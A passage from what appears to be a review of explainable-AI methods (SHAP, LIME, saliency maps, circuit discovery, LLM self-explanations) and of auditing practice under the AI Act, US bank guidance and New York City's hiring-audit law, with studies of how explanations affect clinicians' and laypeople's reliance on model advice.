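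Later work has made the test's results for particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, so the original test could fail a method that works. Researchers still use the test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it only as a complementary check with known shortcomings. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it describes the network's calculation correctly.

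### When two explanations conflict

Many companies run several explanation methods on the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

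Explanation methods can still disagree about the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank the 17 inputs of a credit risk model by overall importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but put them in different orders. The rank correlation for those eight was 0.43 (identical orders would give 1), which could easily arise by chance with so few inputs. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Agreement about most of the top ten is little help to a lender that must state its principal reasons for a decision.

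Two conflicting explanations can both be correct because, as Sarpong and Commey argue, the methods often measure different things. Suppose a linear model subtracts 20 points from an applicant's score for each unpaid bill, and the average applicant has one. A method that measures the local slope, as LIME roughly does, reports −20 for bills. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP multiplies the weight by the applicant's distance from the average, so an applicant with one unpaid bill gets −20 × (1 − 1) = 0. Paying the bill would raise her score by 20 points, but someone who read the zero as "makes no difference" would tell her that paying it wouldn't help.

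### Why SHAP answers "what if" badly

One team studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this example and proves that the inference does not hold in general.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on that input's curve. Suppose someone uses the credit for income to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Take the chance of recognising a rise and the chance of recognising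 a fall, each for the model where that chance is lowest. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof relies on SHAP's comparison with the average, which makes its credits depend on how the model treats people who are nothing like the applicant. Changing the model only for those people can set the credit for her income to any number, even though the model stays the same near her. SHAP can therefore assign her income the same credit in a model where extra income helps her and in one where it hurts her. The theorem applies to flexible models, such as neural networks, but not to linear ones.

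The effect appears even in a model with four cases. Suppose a lender adds 1 percent to the interest rate of existing customers, whether or not they have a guarantor. New customers pay an extra 4 percent without a guarantor and nothing extra with one. If all four types are equally common, the average surcharge is 1.5 percent. Consider an existing customer with a guarantor, who pays an extra 1 percent.

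- If SHAP reveals her status first, the expected surcharge falls from 1.5 to 1, and the guarantor then changes nothing.
- If it reveals the guarantor first, the expected surcharge falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and her status then raises it to 1.

Her status gets the average of −0.5 and +0.5, which is 0. The guarantor gets the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5. Yet her surcharge depends only on her status, not on the guarantor. This result comes from the rates for new customers, which she will never pay. The credits contain no estimation error, and both versions of SHAP give the same ones because the two inputs are independent.

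*The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how to build such models at will by adjusting the outputs far from the case being explained. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds an example with continuous inputs and outputs. Constructed models don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three collections of images, then used the credits to infer which way an input would move the output and whether it mattered at all near the case. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but no method did on the images.

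The networks for the tables were small, and the researchers examined only 20 cases per dataset. They did not test the boosted trees that SCHUFA and many others use, and SHAP might do better on those. But a bank would need evidence that SHAP works for its own model before using SHAP credits to advise applicants, and anyone able to collect that evidence could answer the applicants' questions without SHAP.

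The direct way to find out whether an input matters is to change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and one wants to detect an effect of 1 percent from a change of up to 5 percent. By their formula, five random changes to a single input would reveal the effect with 92 percent probability. For ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it would take roughly 20,000 runs. This supports the CJEU's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case to use counterfactual explanations, since a company can get them from the model itself.

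*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) advises against using the existing definition of SHAP scores and describes "corrected SHAP scores", which keep the rule for dividing credit but no longer base the credit on the model's average output. The new scores are identical for any two models that always make the same predictions. But a bank that switched to them would be reporting a different quantity under almost the same name.

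### Small changes and new training runs

An explanation should not change much when nothing important has changed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced people's exact age with an age band. The prediction changed for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people, depending on the set-up. But for 45 to 94 percent, the credit SHAP gave to features changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. LIME looked steadier only because its results were noisier to begin with. They were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's across repeated runs, and in four of the six set-ups, switching to age bands changed LIME's credit for age no more than rerunning it did.

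The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, however, and the top three typically stayed the same. A bank that lists its main reasons in order would therefore give almost the same explanation after switching to age bands. But if it told a customer that her age accounted for 30 percent of the result, that figure would partly reflect how an engineer had stored her age. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers instability an unavoidable result of approximating a complicated model with a simpler one, but Patel's numbers suggest that the damage depends on how precise the explanation is.

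Rankings have their own weakness, which appears when a company retrains its model. If two inputs are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and the ratio of her debts to her income, equally good models trained from different random starting points may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about some of them or leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore concludes that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. A computer has checked the proof. The instability appeared in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets examined.

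Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie where the order is unclear, which cuts the share of flips to under 1 percent. This suits a scientist who wants to know which factors predict default, but it is less suitable for a borrower who was refused a loan. The bank used one model, and if income counted most in that model, a notice that cites income is true, even though Caraker and colleagues call it "a coin flip". An average over 24 other models would be a less accurate description of the model that refused her.

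Interpretable models don't avoid the problem either. Caraker and colleagues find the most extreme imbalance in Lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps only a few inputs. When two inputs are nearly interchangeable, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. The resulting formula is easy to read, but a different training run might have kept the other input.

### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

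Companies preparing for the AI Act want to know which explanation method to choose, and Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank ten. A lawyer on the team translated each article into properties an explanation should have, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. The team then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought the article required that property, and averaged the groups into a score between 0 and 1.

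SHAP ranked first for all three sets of duties. The runners-up included Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to extract rules from the model; and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output varies with one input.

| Duty in the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation for the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
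| Articles 13 and 14, information for deployers and supervisors | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

These scores are expert judgements. ChatGPT-4o drafted them, and the researchers then revised every one after reading the literature. They say that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods on the list and do not prove legal compliance. They also found that moderate adjustments to the legal weights did not change the ranking, but this does not test the scores themselves.

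The ranking for Article 86 is fragile. SHAP's score of 0.80 is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. The faithfulness score is based on top marks for crediting only inputs that matter and for overlooking none that do, but exact SHAP values fail on both counts in the surcharge example. If those two marks fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would drop to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues also treat faithfulness to the model as mandatory under Article 86, although the article does not clearly require it.

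### Finding faults with a rough explanation

Defenders of post hoc methods can accept most of this criticism and still find the methods useful. The model that sorted discussion posts classified 94 percent of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The test posts came from the same source, so ordinary validation could not reveal the problem. In further experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts used LIME's explanations to pick the better of two models and to improve a poor one by removing misleading words.

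For debugging, an explanation only has to suggest where to look. A developer who suspects the headers can delete them, retrain the model and see what happens. If LIME had pointed to the wrong words, the developer would have lost only the time spent checking. Even *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which calls the whole field paradoxical and recommends that experts verify outputs instead, accepts that the field's tools are useful for debugging. That doesn't show whether explanations help ordinary users catch more errors.

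An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than one that does. In the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP performed close to chance at detecting whether a model depends on an input it should ignore. So finding nothing odd in a hundred SHAP charts does not show that a model is sound. Relying on these methods also requires trusting the model's owner. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers manipulated SHAP and LIME into giving harmless reasons for a discriminatory model. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, so a dishonest company could build a model that recognises those cases and treats them fairly. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly.

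### Reasons written by language models

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get fluent reasons. These reasons aren't introspective in Sheh and Monteath's sense merely because the same network produces them and the answer. The network writes them as further text, which need not match the calculation behind the answer. Since nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare the text with, researchers test whether the text correctly predicts what the model does.

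*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to edit the input so that its own answer would change. For example, a model that rejected a benefit claim might reply that it would have approved the claim if the applicant had lived alone. The tester makes that edit and runs the model again. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was false. The study also measures how small the edit is, because a model could easily reverse its answer by rewriting the whole claim. A third measure compares the edited words with those that human readers marked as important. A high score on this measure is little evidence of faithfulness, since a model that relied on irrelevant words and correctly listed them would score badly.

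*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the explanation but not the question. The model first answers the question with its own explanation provided. It then rewrites the explanation, with as few changes as possible, to support a different answer. In a new session, it gets the question with the rewritten explanation, and the original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the new answer. This test is doubtful because a model that follows whatever it has just read would always pass, even if its first answer had nothing to do with its explanation.

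A more convincing approach tests whether an explanation helps an outsider predict the model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predict how the first model will answer altered versions of a question, once given only its original answer and once given its explanation as well. The improvement in their accuracy measures how much the explanation reveals. The study found that explanations do improve the predictions, which is evidence that they carry some information about how the model behaves.

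How much this proves depends on which altered applicants the tester includes. For the scoring model that uses missed payments, the false explanation "You moved three times" will still improve predictions if the altered applicants who move often also miss payments. It fails only if the tester includes people who move often and always pay, or people who never move and never pay. A tester who doesn't know what the model uses may not think to include them.

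Leonelli would use the language model only to extract facts, such as employment and income, from a benefit claim. Those facts would go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which experts have set out how each fact affects the probability of the others, and the network would calculate the result. A claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram, and the recorded steps would be the ones that led to the result. Leonelli admits that translating ordinary language into the diagram's categories is an unsolved problem.

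## What can an auditor establish, and with what access?

A borrower who receives an explanation can rarely compare it with the model. An auditor sometimes can, but what she can establish depends on what the company lets her see. With the narrowest access, she can only send the model cases and read its outputs. With access to the internals, she can read the model's formula, decision trees or network weights. She may also get the training data, logs of past decisions and the developers' documentation.

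### Three kinds of access

Under a German rule, an address must not be the only input to a credit score. An auditor can show that a company has obeyed this rule with two queries, because if two files have the same address but get different scores, the score depends on something else too. A complete ban on using addresses would be much harder to check this way. The auditor could change the address in thousands of files and see no effect, but the model might still use it in a file she hadn't tried.

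If an auditor can read the model, and it consists of several hundred decision trees, she can search them for any condition that mentions the applicant's address. If she finds none, the model doesn't use the address, unless another column contains the same information under a different name. For example, a column called "regional factor" might be the average payment record of the applicant's street. She needs the data or the documents to discover that.

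The table below covers other questions about a loan model, using the same reasoning. An auditor with a copy of the model can usually query it too, so the column on internals covers only what she learns by reading it.

| Question | Querying | Reading the internals | Data, logs and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a different fact have changed this applicant's result? | Yes | Yes, if the model is simple enough to work through by hand | Rarely |
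| Does the model approve one group more often? | Yes, for the cases the auditor submits | No | Yes, for real applicants, if the records show who belongs to which group |
| Does the model ever use the address? | Queries can show that it does, but not that it never does | Yes for formulas and trees, with difficulty for large networks | Only if the documents are accurate |
| Do the forecasts come true? | No | No | Yes, for people who got a loan |
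| Did staff overrule the model last March? | No | No | Yes, if someone logged it |
| Where did a fault come from? | Seldom | Sometimes | Often, if the fault began in the data |

The weakness of documents is that the company writes them. The technical file that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems could describe a model that the provider has since changed. An auditor who also has the logs and a copy of the model can rerun some past decisions and check whether the results match.

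### An audit by query alone

Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's model approves 80 percent of applicants from one group but only 75 percent from another. The auditor can't see inside the model, but she can run as many files through it as she likes. She draws a random sample of files from each group and compares the approval rates. The number of files she needs per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

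Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the rates were really equal, she would wrongly report a gap one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so she would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the square bracket comes to 0.3475. Dividing by 0.05² gives 139, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 1,090 files per group.

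Submitting the files takes little work for anyone with automatic access to the model, but a lot for an outsider who has to submit each application through the bank's website. The number of files needed rises quickly as the gap between the groups shrinks. To tell 80 percent from 78 percent, an auditor would need about 6,500 files per group.

If she finds the gap, she still doesn't know why it exists. People in the second group might have lower incomes or shorter credit histories, or the model might use an input that stands in for group membership. She can learn a little more by changing one fact at a time. If she switches the recorded group and no decision changes, the model probably doesn't use that entry directly. But she would also need repayment records to judge whether the remaining gap is justified.

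Sampling can also miss rare errors. Suppose one file in 1,000 contains a garbled date and the model wrongly refuses everyone with such a file. A sample of 1,090 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of these files. If it contains one, the auditor sees one more refusal among more than 200, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. She would need about 3,000 files to be 95 percent sure of including at least one. If she could read the trees, she might notice a branch that refuses people with impossible dates, however few there are.

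An auditor cannot simply ask a company for the reasons behind a decision, because companies can manipulate the explanations they give auditors, as *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

### Two analysts, one network

Reading a model's internals is most useful when the model is simple. Two auditors who read SCHUFA's table of points will agree on how many points a credit card is worth. But a neural network contains millions of numbers, and auditors need further methods to work out what those numbers do.

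One such method is circuit discovery. It estimates how much disrupting each of a network's internal connections would impair a particular behaviour, then keeps the connections that matter most. These form the "circuit" that supposedly produces the behaviour. A provider could describe the circuit in its technical documentation, but the description would be worth little if another competent analyst, using the same tool on the same network, would have produced an incompatible one.

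In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". An analyst has to make seven choices, including how to score the connections, how to disrupt them, how to measure the damage and how large the circuit may be. Mahale took every option from published software and planned to run all 18,480 valid combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Fewer than half of those, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the required standard.

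A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour mainly arises and how many components take part. When Mahale compared the statements in pairs, 73.2 percent of the pairs differed. The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of the settings, was that the behaviour arises mainly in the early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28.5 percent, was that it arises mainly in the late layers and involves few components. A regulator who received both would have to conclude that at least one was wrong or seriously incomplete.

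Some of the disagreement arises because the statement includes the circuit's size, so circuits of different sizes almost automatically get different statements. When Mahale dropped size and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the location. Standardising how analysts measure the damage, the most influential single choice, lowered the original figure only to 59.4 percent.

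The circuits do not seem to be different descriptions of the same mechanism. The typical pair shared 4 percent of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of the test sentences, about what chance would produce given how often each was right. But circuits of equal size agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, so the method does detect something.

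Mahale proposes that a regulator accept such a statement only if a large share of the defensible settings lead to it. The lowest threshold in the study was 80 percent, and even the vaguest statement, a choice between two options meant for the person affected by a decision, reached only 73 percent.

The figure of 73.2 percent treats every combination of settings as equally likely, although analysts with similar training or a common technical standard would tend to make similar choices. The settings that produced a result were also unevenly distributed, with 52 percent using the same one of the four ways of measuring damage. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not run a planned repeat on a second small network by August 2026. It is unknown whether the rate would be higher or lower for a model that a bank or hospital uses.

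Annex IV also requires only a description of a system's general logic, which a provider can give without identifying any circuit. So the study is a reason for caution about one kind of evidence. Its most useful lesson for auditors is to ask how many other reasonable settings the analyst tried.

### How American banks check their models

Bank supervisors have long relied more on records and results than on examining the inner workings of models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) divides validation into three parts.

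The first is conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran. For some models, the agencies consider it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory. A bank can therefore validate a black box that nobody there can follow. It might compare the black box with an explainable boosting machine and study the applicants for whom the two models give different results, although this comparison alone would not establish which model is right.

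Outcomes analysis, the check described earlier for OQ's score, compares the model's forecasts with what happened. In lending, it can't check the forecasts for people the bank refused, because the bank doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. Losses will reveal a model that approves too many bad borrowers, but the bank's records may look excellent even if the model refuses too many good ones.

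Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as products, customers and markets change. A model that predicted well when interest rates were low may do badly after they rise, and the bank may then have to adjust or rebuild it.

The agencies want "effective challenge" from objective experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to do so honestly, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These experts can be the bank's own employees. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about the reviewers' place in the organisation. An outsider might reasonably worry that a bank's staff may find it hard to oppose a profitable model.

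Many banks buy models instead of building them. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to check its results. They do not explain how a bank can understand data it cannot see. In practice, such a bank has query access and its own repayment records, which let it establish whether a bought score predicts well for its own customers. It may still be unable to say why a particular customer scored badly, even though Regulation B requires it to give that customer accurate reasons.

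SR 26-2 also has limited force. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or broken laws. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When the agencies issued it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

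The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing a reliable applicant would therefore seem to count mainly as lost business, or as a legal risk if the refusal breaks the law. However, the agencies regard complexity as a source of risk and expect riskier models to get closer scrutiny, which gives banks a mild reason to prefer simple models.

The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. As a result, it could cover only part of a loan decision. If a language model reads an applicant's documents and fills in a table, and a statistical model then uses the table to calculate a score, the guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model, even though an error by the language model would change the score.

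In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at these newer systems. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong, whatever the technology, so a simple rule-based program that can move money may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

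### New York City's hiring audits

Banks keep most of their validation work private, but New York City requires employers to publish audit results for some software that screens job applicants. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if the tools have had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

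The audit is a version of the query-only comparison. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The loan model with approval rates of 80 and 75 percent would have a ratio of 0.94 and pass easily. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

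Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues systematically searched employers' websites and found 13 different reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching over about 18 months and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey suggests that more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, despite the yearly requirement.

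These numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool does this when its output is the only factor, is the most important factor, or overrides the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. A company can avoid publishing an audit by saying that its recruiters give more weight to something else, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

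The published audits have serious weaknesses. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16 percent used test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which made the audit very likely to find the groups about equal, whatever the real tool does.

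The required measure can also miss disparities that matter to applicants. For tools that give scores, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, men and women might score above the median at the same rate but get interviews at very different rates.

Missing data is an even bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Suppose that 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70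 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Even without this adjustment, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and some groups are very small, so one low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a tool discriminates. In the smaller collection that Wright and colleagues studied, 96 percent of the individual ratios were above 0.8. But neither figure supports the sweeping claims some companies made. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group and the amount of missing data.

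In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller also criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors, the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An agency that checks compliance by reading websites will miss such employers.

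The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The post appeared on the blog of DCI, which carries out these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. With more staff, the department could find more of the employers who should have published an audit. But those employers could still comply with pooled data and a comparison at the median unless the city also changes what an audit must contain.

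## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

Audits are periodic, and one that checks a sample of files can easily miss a rare mistake. For individual decisions, the AI Act relies on a human supervisor, who must be able to interpret the output and override it. Such rules assume that someone who sees why a model gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation, and recording what they decide. On average, explanations improved decisions slightly, but there is little sign that they helped people catch errors.

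### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a model reads 80 out of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor accepts 76 of its 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. She rejects 5 percent of the correct advice (under-reliance) and follows 50 percent of the wrong advice (over-reliance). An explanation that makes her more willing to accept all the model's answers, right or wrong, will reduce her under-reliance but increase her over-reliance.

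To test whether explanations help people catch a model's errors, an experiment has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but it used only cases where the advice was correct. The study could therefore detect whether explanations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice, but not whether they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

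When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used two such measures. If the model predicts m, and a person guesses u₁ before seeing the prediction and u₂ afterwards, then

deviation = |m − u₂|

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Suppose someone values a flat at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million. Her deviation from the prediction is $0.1 million and her weight of advice is 0.75. Someone who started at $1.3 million and stayed there has the same deviation but a weight of 0, because the model didn't influence him. A researcher can't infer over-reliance from either number without also knowing that the model was wrong.

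### Reading a price formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. All participants saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each flat and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

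In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats, learning the true price of each, and then moved on to twelve test flats. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, so they evidently understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-fact black box did in theirs, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely (p = 0.5), even though people would on average have done better by copying the model.

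The last two flats were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who could see the formula could in principle have anticipated this error, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with the black box did (p = 0.003). Their estimates were also further from the true price of a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms than those of the black-box group. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices nearer the American median, gave much the same results.

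This complicates Rudin's argument, because the formula was the model itself and so could not misrepresent it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

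Rudin could fairly reply that she wants experts to study a readable model before anyone uses it, whereas the participants in these experiments were laypeople paid a small flat fee to work through a list of apartments. An expert with enough time would probably question the model's value of $350,000 per bathroom. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that a supervisor will find such flaws while deciding cases.

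### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised trial that ran from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 American hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each clinician received two cases without a model's predictions, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the model's predictions.

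Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, which includes both no effect and a recovery of more than half the loss.

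The explanations did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have known that the basis for the model's diagnosis was bad, but the diagnosis could still have been right. To find out, she would have had to diagnose the patient from the X-ray and the notes, as she would have without an explanation.

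Another randomised study compared two types of explanation. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray, much as a prototype network would present it. Expert radiologists prepared both types of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI system.

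When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct in 92.8 percent of cases and those who saw typical examples in 85.3 percent. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice was right in six of eight cases, so overall accuracy was about 75 percent with boxes and 70 percent with examples. On these figures, accuracy would be higher with boxes as long as the advice was right more than a quarter of the time. So a hospital might sensibly choose the boxes even though they didn't detectably help physicians catch errors. Physicians also accepted advice with boxes faster, whether it was right or wrong. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

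Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

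### Reasons from language models

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can check against her own knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: an answer without explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

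| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30.4% |

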